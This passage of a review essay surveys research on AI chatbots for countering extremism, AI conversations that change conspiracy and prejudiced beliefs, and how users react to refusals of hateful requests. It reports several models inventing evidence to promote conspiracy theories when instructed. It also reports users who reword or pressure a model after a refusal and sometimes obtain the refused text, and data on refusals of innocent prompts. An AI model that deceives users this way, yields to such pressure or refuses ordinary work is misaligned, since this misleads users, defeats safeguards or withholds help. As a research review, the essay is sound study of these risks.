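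The other, Aldous, talked to 52 former members of terrorist groups in Indonesia and the Philippines in 2025. Its maker, Mythos Labs, says that after three months 61% presented a lower risk and none a higher one. The company's figures come without a control group, and Aldous itself generates risk assessments. The participants were also in rehabilitation programmes, which may have helped them, and they had a reason to sound reformed because they knew that the programme's administrators would see what they wrote.

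Waiting to see who reoffends would not settle the matter either. Only about 3% of 629 people convicted of terrorism in the United States committed another offence, according to a study Champion cites. At that rate, one or two of the 52 would reoffend without any chatbot. Even a very effective chatbot could hardly reduce that number enough for researchers to notice.

Blasiak (2026), in *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE*, concludes that chatbots remain largely untested in preventing and countering violent extremism. The practitioners in his workshops all agreed that chatbots should help people reach human support, not replace it. Referral therefore depends on whether the service is still open and works with extremists. A link to one that has closed or doesn't do this work could leave a user less willing to ask for help again.

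### Keeping someone talking without treating everyone as a suspect

Taylor argues for continuing a conversation because, if an assistant ends it after someone reveals a crisis, nobody else knows and the person may get no help. In February 2026, the Canadian government threatened to intervene after OpenAI revealed that it had banned a user who later carried out a deadly school shooting, and that it had not told the authorities. Reuters also cites research in which heavier moderation drove sympathisers of militant groups to less regulated services such as Telegram.

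An assistant can refuse to write propaganda and still ask the user what has happened, so Taylor's case for keeping people talking doesn't justify supplying hateful text. Keeping someone talking doesn't help if the assistant agrees with them, a risk that audits of chatbots test separately. Nobody has shown that people who keep talking to an assistant become less dangerous or accept a referral, which is the weakness in Taylor's case.

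False alarms are a serious obstacle because so few users are dangerous. Suppose one user in 10,000 is moving towards violence, and a detector catches 90% of such users while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag almost 10,000. ISD's experience suggests that real detectors also need a lot of checking. Its software looked only at people who commented on pages linked to extremism, but staff selected just about half of the sample it had flagged.

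The harm from a false alarm depends on what follows. A novelist may be annoyed if an assistant asks whether they are all right, but could face an investigation if it reports them to the police. Davey and colleagues warn that such programmes should operate only where referral procedures respect human rights, because elsewhere people could face unlawful detention or torture. An assistant can therefore offer help on fairly weak evidence, but a company needs much stronger evidence before it contacts the authorities.

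Reporting also threatens the openness these conversations depend on. Taylor says people in distress tell chatbots things they would be embarrassed to tell a person. If they expect the chatbot to report them, they may hide their plans or switch to one that won't. Mythos Labs says 80% of the former militants chose to talk to Aldous even though they knew about the monitoring. However, people in a rehabilitation programme may feel obliged to cooperate. At the least, an assistant should not promise confidentiality that its company won't provide.

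Referral is rarely the right answer to the four example requests. A user who wants one crude joke about an ethnic group has given no sign of moving towards violence, and offering a deradicalisation service would seem absurd or insulting. It would be equally misplaced for the content moderator in request D. Referral makes more sense if the user in request A praises attackers, says violence is the only option left or asks how to join a group, or if the teenager in request B starts to write about physically hurting the classmate.

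It is harder to tell whether a referral suits request C. Some people who believe that Jews control the banks go on to support violence, but most probably never will, and a referral would leave the false claim unanswered. For those who won't, it matters more whether an assistant can change a belief by discussing the evidence, which researchers have tested in randomised conversations.

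## Randomised conversations with AI: correction, empathy and perspective-taking

In most of these randomised experiments, participants rate a belief or a group, chat with an AI instructed either to persuade them or to discuss something harmless, and then repeat their ratings. Because the researchers write the AI's instructions, they can compare facts with empathy more directly than was possible in the Twitter experiments. The drawback is that these experiments mostly measure questionnaire answers, often within minutes of the chat.

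The approach became well known through *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, a 2024 paper by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. A chatbot tried to talk each participant out of a conspiracy theory they believed. According to *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026), three rounds of conversation reduced belief by 19.4%, compared with 2.9% in the control group, and the effect was just as strong two months later. But many of the theories, such as those about the Kennedy assassination or hidden aliens, involve no hatred of a group. A belief about Jews might be harder to change if prejudice sustains it.

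### Arguing with believers in antisemitic conspiracy theories

An experiment by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, comes close to testing request C. The Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published the report. In January 2025 the researchers showed about 2,400 American adults six antisemitic claims, including one that a secretive group with significant Jewish influence controls governments and media. About half of the participants (1,224) rated at least one claim above the midpoint of a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". The participants came from an online panel with roughly equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents, so this share isn't an estimate for the whole country.

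The 1,224 believers described their theory and their evidence for it in their own words. An AI condensed this into one statement, and they rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned them to three groups:

- The *debunking* group discussed the theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to make the strongest case it could against it and to focus mostly on facts instead of scolding.
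- The *control* group chatted with the same model about working from home.
- The *bare statement* group had the chat about working from home, and then read a message that an AI had evaluated their belief and judged it to be a conspiracy theory, and that conspiracy theories are dangerous. The message gave no counter-arguments.

This table gives the effect of debunking in points on 100-point scales, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

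| Outcome | Compared with the control group | Compared with the bare statement |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the theory | 13.1 lower (10.5 to 15.7) | 9.3 lower (6.4 to 12.1) |
| Favourability towards Jews, all participants | No significant change | No significant change |
| Favourability towards Jews, 266 participants who began below 50 | 7.3 higher (3.5 to 11.2) | 6.1 higher (2.1 to 10.0) |

The fall of 13.1 points is similar to the falls of 16.8 and 12.3 points in the 2024 paper's two experiments, so the link with prejudice doesn't seem to have made these beliefs resistant to facts. But average confidence in the debunking group fell from 82 to 67, which means the average participant still believed the claim more than they doubted it.

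Only 266 of the 1,224 believers rated Jews unfavourably at the start. Many people can apparently believe that Jewish families manipulate world events and still report a neutral or favourable view of Jews. This helps explain why favourability didn't rise on average, since most participants reported little dislike to begin with. People with very low scores tend to score higher the second time anyway, but this would have happened in the control group too, so it can't explain the 7.3-point rise.

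Debunking was somewhat less effective among people who believed most strongly in the six antisemitic theories overall, and among those who viewed Jews least favourably. These are probably the users whose beliefs do the most harm.

About five weeks later, 896 participants answered the questions again. Rabb and colleagues estimate that 49% of the immediate change in belief remained, along with 53% of the change in favourability among those who began unfavourable. Average confidence in the debunking group rose only slightly, from 67 to 70, and the gap narrowed largely because confidence in the control group fell. The favourability estimate is less certain, because when the researchers simply compared the groups at this point, they found a significant difference in belief but not in favourability.

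In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debunking conversation with an AI lowers belief more than the facts alone. They ran their experiments soon after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Debunking lowered participants' confidence in their theories by 7.0 points in the first experiment and 7.5 in the second compared with an unrelated chat, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points compared with a list of the known facts.

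The conversation may have worked better because it could respond to each person's own reasons. In the antisemitism experiment, 44% of the claims made in support of the belief that Jews control governments and media were each made by only one participant, so a standard list would miss many of them. But a chat also demands more attention than a list, which may account for some of the difference.

The effects were about half as large as for older theories, perhaps because there was less evidence to cite. In the Trump experiment, where almost nobody knew anything about the gunman's motives, the model relied less on facts and more on urging caution, asking questions and recommending credible sources. An assistant could do the same for a user who blames an ethnic group for an attack that happened yesterday, but it would probably persuade fewer people.

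### A label without an argument

An assistant might answer request C with "I can't agree with that, because it's a harmful conspiracy theory." Like the bare statement, this refusal labels the user's view without giving a reason to think it false. The two comparisons in the table imply that the label alone lowered confidence by about four points. On average, it didn't harden people's beliefs, which the theory of reactance gives some reason to fear, but the argument lowered confidence by more than three times as much.

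The result for the bare statement also makes it less likely that participants changed their answers merely to please the researchers. The statement made the researchers' preferred answer quite clear, yet participants' confidence fell much less after reading it than after a debunking conversation. This doesn't rule out politeness entirely, because a long argument may create more pressure to concede than a single message.

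The message only partly resembled a refusal. Nobody in this group had asked the AI to confirm anything, so the message didn't deny them what they wanted. It also came after a harmless chat about another subject. Rabb and colleagues measured belief, but a user who is refused may become angry, reword the request or look for a website that agrees. Their result is a good reason for an assistant to add evidence when it disagrees with someone, but we can learn little from it about how people react to a refusal.

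### Facts, empathy and roleplay about refugees

Attitudes to refugees partly reflect how much responsibility people feel for strangers and whether they see them as a threat, so hostility to refugees doesn't always depend on a false claim that someone could correct. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of conversation about refugees in three preregistered experiments with 1,358 people in Britain and Kenya. The chatbot used gpt-oss-20b, a relatively small open model from OpenAI.

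- *Debunking* asked participants about their concerns and answered with data, in a neutral tone.
- The *interview* asked them to explain their own values and reasons, and added no facts or counter-arguments.
- The *empathy* conversation asked them to consider the fear, loss and uncertainty that refugees experience.
- The *roleplay* put them in a refugee's place, for example leaving home or arriving at a border, and asked what they thought and felt.

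So the empathy conversation was an extended empathy appeal, and the roleplay was a form of perspective-taking. One control group chatted about cats and dogs, and another group read a flyer with facts about refugees. The table shows results from the first two experiments, in points on 100-point scales, relative to the chat about pets. "Support" includes willingness to help and a sense of responsibility. An asterisk marks a p-value of 0.05 or less after correction for multiple tests.

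| Conversation | Support, Britain | Policies, Britain | Support, Kenya | Policies, Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | +9.7* | +5.7* | +12.6* | +6.0* |
| Empathy | +3.6* | +2.5* | +5.6* | +5.7* |
| Interview | +2.9* | +1.0 | +5.5* | +0.9 |
| Debunking | +1.1 | +1.3 | +6.9* | +6.4* |

Participants became more willing to help refugees, but none of the conversations significantly changed a third outcome, people's perceptions of refugees, such as how warm or trustworthy they seemed.

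The evidence is strongest for roleplay, but the roleplay conversation also lasted twelve rounds, compared with six for the other three conversations. Bashardoust and colleagues report that it still increased support after they adjusted for conversation length. It also outperformed the flyer by 7.5 points in Britain and 8.4 in Kenya. The flyer must also have made the researchers' sympathies fairly obvious, so it is less likely that roleplay did better only because participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In neither country did the empathy conversation significantly outperform the flyer, which was a page of facts.

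The third experiment, with 554 people in Britain, tested whether the effects lasted. Two weeks after the roleplay, support for refugees was 5.9 points higher than in the control group (p = 0.118) and support for policies was 9.6 points higher (p = 0.070). Neither difference was significant, but the estimates were less precise this time because the researchers had taken no measurements before the conversations. The effect on support for policies was also no smaller than it had been immediately after the roleplay (7.6 points). It therefore remains unclear whether the effects last.

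### Shared identity and AI that speaks for the other side

Another approach is to change whom people think of as "us". Jeboda and colleagues analysed conversations between GPT-4o and 658 White Americans about immigrants from Latin America. Over five rounds, the chatbot argued either that everyone shares one American identity, that immigrants can be both American and Latin American, or that the two groups are separate. A control group talked about technology. The first two arguments reduced participants' tendency to see immigrants as a separate group by about 0.3 SD.

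This change did not lead to detectable action. Participants could sign up for emails from three organisations that help immigrants, and none of the conversations significantly affected how many they chose. People who heard about a shared identity said they were more willing to act on immigrants' behalf, but willingness did not differ significantly in a test across all four groups.

The experiment is also flawed because the researchers excluded participants who couldn't identify afterwards what the chatbot had talked about. This removed about a third of the shared-identity group and a quarter of the dual-identity group, but only 2% of the control group. The people who remained in the first two groups may have been more attentive or more sympathetic than those in the control group, a difference that random assignment should prevent.

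In *AI-mediated contact*, a chatbot stands in for a member of the other group. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had Democrats and Republicans talk to a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the other party. In one of their five studies, 1,069 people then chose between talking to a real opponent for three minutes and thinking about their own death for three minutes, and had to do whichever they chose. Of those who had talked to the political chatbot, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had chatted about cats and dogs.

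The change in feelings was larger but short-lived. In another of the studies, Democrats' warmth towards Republicans rose by 9.8 points on a 100-point scale immediately after the chat. A week later the difference was about one point and no longer significant. The transcripts suggest that the political bots stood out mainly for giving information that contradicted stereotypes, and less for being friendly. For example, Democrats had greatly underestimated how much Republicans cared about buying environmentally friendly products.

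This method would be risky for ethnic groups. The bots in the environmental study expressed more extreme views than real supporters of either party, but they still improved people's guesses about supporters' views because those guesses had been even less accurate. A bot that played "a typical Muslim" might make similar errors and teach users a new stereotype.

Hata, Chujo and colleagues (2026) reduced this risk in *GroupEnvoy* by basing their bot on a real discussion among Chinese students in Japan. Japanese students who talked with it did not improve significantly more than those who read the same material in a document, but the study was small and could easily have missed a difference. Participants also found it hard to picture the individual students because the bot spoke for the whole group. An assistant may do better to quote named people who have described their own experiences.

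### Why correction and perspective-taking seem to disagree

Debunking reduced belief in antisemitic theories by 13 points but barely affected British people's support for refugees. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Rabb and colleagues asked about a claim the participant had just put into words, which the AI then addressed. Bashardoust and colleagues didn't measure any particular false belief, so their debunking may have corrected some false beliefs without affecting the results. Both teams also asked similar questions about people's general view of the group, and neither correction nor perspective-taking changed that view on average.

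The participants also differed. Everyone in the antisemitism experiment believed the theory they discussed, while the British participants in the refugee experiments were slightly left of centre on average, and many may have had no misconceptions to correct. People can accept accurate figures about refugees and still feel no duty to help them. Imagining themselves at a border seems more likely to change that feeling than more figures would.

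In Kenya, debunking increased support for refugees about as much as the empathy conversation did, which doesn't fit a strict division between the two methods. Kenyan participants had had much more contact with refugees, and perhaps more of their concerns were practical ones that data could address. With only about 40 people in each group, the result could also be due to chance.

On current evidence, facts work better against a specific false claim, and perspective-taking works better when someone is reluctant to help. But none of these experiments tried perspective-taking on people who believed an antisemitic theory, so it might work there too. The AIs also had different instructions. Claude was told to argue as strongly as it could, while the refugee chatbot was told to avoid confrontation. A more forceful refugee chatbot might have persuaded more people in Britain.

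### What this suggests for requests A and C

The user in request C has a specific false belief, so correction is a natural response. An assistant could say plainly that Jews do not control the banks, ask what persuaded the user that they do, and respond to the answer. Someone who mentions the Rothschild family needs different facts from someone who has noticed Jewish names among bank executives. A single reply will probably achieve less than the conversations in the experiment, and even after those, the average believer was still more convinced than not.

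Agreeing with a user's claim could strengthen their belief in it about as much as correction would weaken it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had Americans talk to GPT-4o about conspiracy theories they were unsure of. Belief fell by 12.9 points when GPT-4o argued against the theory and rose by 11.9 when it argued in favour. A brief "yes, that's right" would presumably have less effect than a whole conversation, but a user who half believes the claim about banks could become much more certain if an assistant supplied fluent arguments for it.

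Request A may contain nothing to correct, because a post that mocks an ethnic group's accent makes no factual claim. Perspective-taking seems more suitable, but the version that worked best took twelve rounds, and few people who want a quick joke would complete them. An assistant could realistically offer a sentence or two about how the post would feel to members of the group. The public replies to hateful tweets are better evidence for such a short appeal than the refugee experiments are.

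Correction is useful for request A when the joke depends on a claim, such as that most members of the group are criminals. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the chat, and say how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the proportion willing to publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion willing to publish one opposing it rose by 22.

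Arguments in favour of a theory affected these posts much less, even when they changed what people believed. Participants may have been more careful about what they would say in public than about what they believed. If so, a correction might stop some posts even when it doesn't change the user's mind. However, nobody published anything, and the participants had begun with an open mind, whereas the user in request A already wants to publish the post.

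### People who did not volunteer

Participants in experiments like these are usually paid and have agreed to have a conversation. Random assignment can't remove this difference between them and people who want a racist joke.

*Taming Toxic Talk* shows how much this may matter. The Reddit users in that experiment were not paid, and their behavior did not detectably change. Those who had been more toxic beforehand were more likely to be hostile to the bot. As in the antisemitism experiment, the people with the most to change seem to have been the hardest to reach.

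Rabb and colleagues describe getting believers to engage as a central challenge for debunking bots. An assistant avoids part of this problem because the user in request C starts the conversation and chooses the subject, but the user can still leave after one sentence. The experimental results are therefore a better guide to users who stay and argue than to everyone who makes a request.

### Attitudes and actions

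In *Taming Toxic Talk*, users who reflected on their behavior during the conversation didn't improve measurably more than other users. Many already knew their comments were toxic, so a lack of awareness was not what kept them from changing. Jeboda and colleagues found that their chatbot changed how people saw immigrants but not how many emails they signed up for. They cite two large studies in which arguments also changed political attitudes, but the change in attitudes was unrelated to actions such as signing a petition.

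Other conversations have affected real choices, as with the 67% of partisans who chose to meet an opponent. In the final study of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for the charity Save the Children.

The conversations in the donation study tried directly to change the action it measured, whereas the conversations about immigrants focused on identity and did not directly address the sign-ups. This suggests that in request A an assistant should talk about the post and not about the user's general opinion of the group. The comparison has a weakness, because most people already approve of giving to children's charities, while someone who decides not to share a racist joke may be giving up a laugh from friends.

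### Persuasion that nobody asked for

The more persuasive AI becomes, the more seriously companies should take the objection that it should not change users' opinions uninvited. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI changed political attitudes more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had researched the issues and could win £1,000. The advantage disappeared when the AI had to write at human length and speed and faced coached debaters. It therefore seems to persuade largely by producing information faster than a user can check it while reading. A company that quietly used this ability on its users would have a worrying amount of influence, even if it began by changing opinions that most people find repugnant.

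Whether a reply is manipulative depends partly on what the user asked for. In request C, the user asks the assistant to endorse a claim, so explaining why the claim is false is an honest answer. In request A, the user asks for a post and hasn't invited a discussion of their views. The assistant can reasonably explain why it is declining, which may include how the post would affect the group. Steering the user into a long roleplay in the hope of changing their attitudes goes much further, and the assistant should get the user's agreement first.

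Some of the experiments relied on concealment that an assistant could not justify. Jeboda and colleagues told participants that they would discuss a randomly chosen topic, and hid the chatbot's instructions. They had ethical approval and explained the study afterwards, but users of a commercial product might never learn what the chatbot had been instructed to do.

Openness could make persuasion less effective. One Reddit user in *Taming Toxic Talk* accused the bot of trying to control people's thoughts by controlling their speech, and recipients of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's messages broke off contact when they learned its purpose. Rabb and colleagues worry that believers may see a debunking bot as part of the conspiracy, but they still suggest being open about the model's goals, which could reduce that suspicion. An assistant could give its reasons once, briefly enough for the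 user to check, and continue only if the user wants to argue.

### The same skill can spread prejudice

AI can persuade people to believe a conspiracy theory as well as to doubt one. In the first two experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants rated the AI that promoted a theory as more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and thought its arguments were stronger. People enjoy having their suspicions confirmed, so a company can't rely on user ratings to detect this kind of harm.

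When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its attempts to promote theories raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, while debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points. Part of the remaining harm came from true facts that were misleading without context. In other experiments, a second conversation that corrected the AI's false claims brought belief below its original level, but the correction came immediately, before the new belief had time to settle.

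The researchers asked four newer models to promote theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. This shows that a capable model can resist such instructions, but its maker can't assume that it will.

The risk is a strong objection to an assistant that will argue for anything, but a weaker one to correcting false claims, because people who want to spread prejudice can use AI to do so whether or not assistants also make corrections. Jeboda and colleagues' results are mildly reassuring, since the conversations that stressed differences between Americans and immigrants did not significantly increase division. But they tested only one short chat, and more capable models have long since been released.

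Perspective-taking is harder to protect with an instruction to be accurate, because a roleplay is fiction. It could just as easily cast the user as someone a refugee has attacked. Each detail might be realistic, yet the user could come away more hostile to refugees in general. None of these experiments tested such a roleplay, so a company that wanted to offer immersive scenes to reduce prejudice would first need to find out how easily users could use them to increase it.

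## Experiments on how users react to refusals

The people in those experiments had agreed to a conversation, and nobody had refused them anything. Someone who makes request A or request B expects a piece of text, and being refused it may make them less willing to listen to whatever else the assistant says. Some researchers have asked volunteers to rate refusals, and others have looked at what real users did after being refused.

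### Ratings of five kinds of answer

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how the type of answer and the user's motive affect people's reactions. In the study, 480 people in the United States each sent two ready-made queries to each of four chatbots. The queries looked neutral, but each came with a motive for the participant to adopt. One query asked for classic jokes, and the participant played either a humorist compiling a coffee-table book (the benign version) or someone who wanted jokes to offend certain groups with (the malicious version).

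GPT-4o wrote the answers in advance. Half of the participants received full compliance when their motive was benign and a refusal when it was malicious, and the other half received the reverse. Each participant saw four forms of refusal once each: a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons, redirection, and *partial compliance*, which is an answer that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague. Participants rated each answer on seven-point scales right after reading it, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings.

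This table gives the average ratings implied by the researchers' estimates. The last two columns combine both motives.

| Answer | Satisfaction, benign motive | Satisfaction, malicious motive | Frustration | Ethical appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.7 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| Refusal with reasons | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
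| Bare refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 3.6 |

Zheng and colleagues report that partial compliance reduced negative perceptions by more than 50% compared with a bare refusal. That percentage compares how much each response increased negative perceptions relative to full compliance. Frustration was 2.85 points higher after a bare refusal than after full compliance, and 1.11 points higher after partial compliance, which is a 61% smaller increase. The frustration score itself was only about a third lower after partial compliance than after a bare refusal.

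Participants liked full compliance best even when they were playing someone with a malicious motive. Zheng and colleagues call this concerning, but it is less alarming than it sounds. They had screened every answer for harmful content, including the fully compliant ones, so a participant playing someone who wanted material to use against a group received ordinary jokes.

The researchers also write that people with malicious motives took refusals worse than people with benign ones. But their estimates in the table imply that people with malicious motives took bare refusals and refusals with reasons better. The confusion arises because their statistical model includes a separate effect for whether the answer suited the motive. In this experiment, the motive and the answer together determine this fit, so the model can't separate the effects. Participants playing a malicious user may have taken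 these refusals better because they saw why the chatbot refused.

One of the four chatbots dealt with offensive language, the category closest to a hateful request. Users' queries to it asked for jokes, satire, memes, film dialogue or hip-hop lyrics. Participants rated its answers as slightly less compliant (by 0.18 points) than those about dangerous topics. But Zheng and colleagues didn't compare the types of refusal within this category, where each type received only about 120 sets of ratings, so the experiment can't show which refusal works best for offensive language. None of the queries closely resembled request A, which asks openly for an attack.

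### What makes a refusal more acceptable

Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared four styles of denial in two studies, one on technical limits and one on policy restrictions. Participants found brief denials with no reason the most frustrating, and they generally appreciated denials that diverted them to something else. Reasons and redirection also helped in the later experiment by Zheng and colleagues, but satisfaction with both remained well below the middle of the scale.

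Explanations may also help less when users see them often. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people evaluated an AI system's answers to 18 questions. Explanations made people more satisfied with refusals only when refusals were infrequent. The system refused because it lacked reliable information, not because the questions were harmful, so the result may not apply to hateful requests. Still, Twitter's prompts to reconsider also had less effect after the first time, and someone who asks for slurs every day probably won't keep reading the same explanation.

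Votes by users of Chatbot Arena suggest that refusals on ethical grounds are especially unpopular. On the site, a user sends a prompt, sees answers from two models and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed almost 50,000 of these comparisons. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, refusals that cited a technical limit won 16%, and ethical refusals won 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers. They did better when they were longer or stayed closer to the content of the prompt, so users may mind a refusal less when it deals with what they asked.

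Many of these users had asked for something fairly innocent, such as a light-hearted joke or help with cheating in a video game. OpenAI's moderation software flagged only 30% of the prompts that models had refused on ethical grounds. Refusals won 11% of the time when the software flagged the prompt as harassment and 17% when it flagged the prompt as hate. This could mean that users accept a refusal more readily when the reason is obvious, but the figure for hate represents about seven wins in 41 comparisons. The other model may also have refused more of these prompts, which would have made it easier for a refusal to win.

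### Reactance and loss of face

Reactance is one explanation for these reactions. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* draws on another, the linguistic theory of *face*, which is the image of ourselves that we want other people to accept. People want others to value that image, and they also want to act without interference. A refusal threatens both wishes. Speakers can soften the threat with an apology or an explanation, though this somewhat lowers their own standing. Criticism increases the threat, and even a helpful suggestion imposes a little because it tells the other person what to do instead.

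The two explanations suggest slightly different ways for an assistant to refuse. If reactance is the main problem, the assistant should make clear that the user is still free to decide what to do. If users mainly fear losing face, it should avoid implying that they are bad people. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, finds that chatbots' refusals tend to open with an apology and then raise the moral stakes, so the apology may do little to protect the user's face.

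Users who meant no harm have the most reason to feel judged by a refusal. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), people who had used chatbots for mental health support said they felt insulted and surveilled when a chatbot treated an innocent message as risky. Some wanted it to ask what they meant before refusing. The novelist in request D would probably feel the same way, and one question about what the hateful lines are for could prevent the misunderstanding.

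*Ironic Effects of Antiprejudice Messages*, a 2011 paper by Lisa Legault, Jennifer Gutsell and Michael Inzlicht, is the best-known evidence that pressure can increase prejudice. In two experiments, controlling messages that pressed people to be less prejudiced left them more prejudiced than people who received no message. Autonomy-supporting messages, which encouraged people to find their own reasons for avoiding prejudice, had the opposite effect. If this applied to refusals, an assistant would do better to say "What you post is up to you, but I won't write this" than "You must not say things like that."

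Relying on that would be rash, because the experiments were small and nobody in them had asked for anything, so they could not show how people respond when someone denies their request. Two larger experiments on hateful views also found no general backlash against disapproval. In the experiment by Rabb and colleagues, calling an antisemitic belief a dangerous conspiracy theory slightly lowered people's confidence in it, and in the one by Gennaro and colleagues, disapproving replies on Twitter did not increase xenophobic posts. Wording that respects the user's freedom has no drawback, but we can only guess that it helps in a refusal.

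The gentlest wording may not be the most effective. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) studied chatbots that correct what a user intends to do, and described a trade-off between avoiding reactance and keeping people engaged.

### Whether users leave, argue or try again

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied what people do after a refusal, which ratings can't show, without deliberately giving anyone harmful text. Because language models choose their words partly at random, the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev compared such cases in the logs of 15 models, including several versions of GPT-4. The method assumes that chance decides which of two similar prompts the model refuses, and that nothing about the users explains the difference in what they do next.

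Kireyev could make precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance that a user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, it had no clear effect. For one version of GPT-4, short refusals reduced the chance of another message by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6, which fits the finding that people dislike bare refusals. But the model may have given long refusals to different kinds of prompts than short ones.

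Most users who continued the conversation after a refusal kept pursuing their request. Leaving aside empty messages, 58% of their next messages repeated or reworded the request, and a further 20% tried to trick or pressure the model into complying. After the model complied, only 6.5% of messages used such tactics. Complaints were eight times as common after a refusal as after compliance. In one set of logs, when users simply tried again, they often got the text the model had refused to write.

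So a second refusal matters at least as much as the first, and users learn to keep pushing if the assistant gives in. However, the logs include sexual and violent requests as well as hateful ones, and they come from research platforms that attract enthusiasts and people testing the models. They also can't show whether users who left had dropped the idea or opened a different chatbot.

### Chatbots that users insult

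A field test with a voice assistant came closer to measuring a change in behavior. In *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, Li, Soylu and Manning (2021) studied 13,276 conversations in which people said something offensive to a chatbot on Amazon's Alexa. The chatbot followed one scripted strategy throughout each conversation, and the researchers counted how many conversations contained another offensive remark. This table shows five of the eight strategies.

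| Strategy | What the chatbot said | Conversations with another offence |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Why did you say that?" | 95% |
| Avoidance | "I'd rather not talk about that." | 92% |
| Avoidance and a new topic | The same, then a question such as who the user's favorite musician was | 47% |
| Reproach and a new topic | That the remark was suggestive and they shouldn't discuss it, then the question | 47% |
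| Sympathy and a new topic | That it was sorry to disappoint the user, then the question | 43% |

Changing the subject roughly halved the number of people who offended again. The redirected conversations also lasted longer, so these users were offensive less often despite having more opportunities. The "sympathy" was empathy towards the user. The chatbot expressed regret that it couldn't join in and didn't mention anybody's hurt feelings. This approach did slightly better than avoidance with a new topic, by 3.5 points, but Li, Soylu and Manning want more data before relying on that difference.

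A short reproach did no worse than polite avoidance, provided that the chatbot then moved on. Li, Soylu and Manning worry that changing the subject without objecting could teach people that abuse goes unnoticed, and their results suggest that a chatbot can object with little loss of effectiveness. Asking users why they had said something offensive was the least effective strategy, and users also responded with a good deal of hostility to the similar question in *Taming Toxic Talk*. Asking a novelist what a passage is for is different, because it doesn't imply that the novelist has done anything wrong.

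The test followed up a laboratory study by Hyojin Chin, Lebogang Wame Molefi and Mun Yong Yi (2020), in which people were abusive to three conversational agents. One agent avoided the abuse, one responded with empathy and one counterattacked. Participants felt less anger and more guilt with the empathetic agent, and rated it the most capable. Chin and colleagues measured these emotions because guilt and shame can restrain aggression, but they did not track whether the abuse stopped.

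Comparing these studies also shows that a response people rate highly can still fail to stop abuse in most conversations. In *Let's Change the Subject*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) asked crowd workers to judge how voice assistants respond to sexual harassment, and "polite refusal" consistently scored well. In the Alexa test, however, users offended again in 92% of conversations where the assistant replied only with a polite "I'd rather not talk about that."

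Users directed their abuse at these chatbots, and more than half of the offensive remarks to the Alexa bot were sexual. Many users may have wanted only a reaction, and changing the subject didn't give them one. The teenager in request B, however, wants a message for a classmate, so a question about music would probably seem evasive.

### Why satisfaction is a poor measure of harm

Nearly all the rating studies measure how the user feels, so they don't capture the view of someone like the classmate in request B. If an assistant wrote a devastating insult, the teenager might give it the top rating. Choosing refusals by user satisfaction alone would therefore push a company towards compliance, which Zheng and colleagues' participants rated highest whatever their motive.

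Satisfaction isn't a reliable guide to what is good for the user. Nahar and colleagues' participants were more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals, although they recognised that the invented answers were less accurate than the true ones. Because people like to receive an answer, it is hard to tell whether users rate a refusal highly because it persuaded them or only because it looked more like an answer.

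Zheng and colleagues' participants were also playing a role. A person told to imagine wanting offensive jokes has no grudge against the group the jokes target, no friends waiting to read them, and no reason to look elsewhere when a chatbot refuses. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't confirm whether participants stayed in their roles. Even if they did, nobody intended to hurt anyone, so there was no harmful act for a better refusal to prevent.

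Designers can't assume that the refusal users rate highest prevents the most harm, and it could even prevent less than an unpopular one. A user who feels ashamed of having asked for a racist post may resent the assistant but still give up the idea, while a user who enjoys a friendly refusal may write the post without help. Pleasing users and preventing harm don't always conflict, though. In the study by Chin and colleagues, the agent that made people feel guiltier also earned the best rating for capability.

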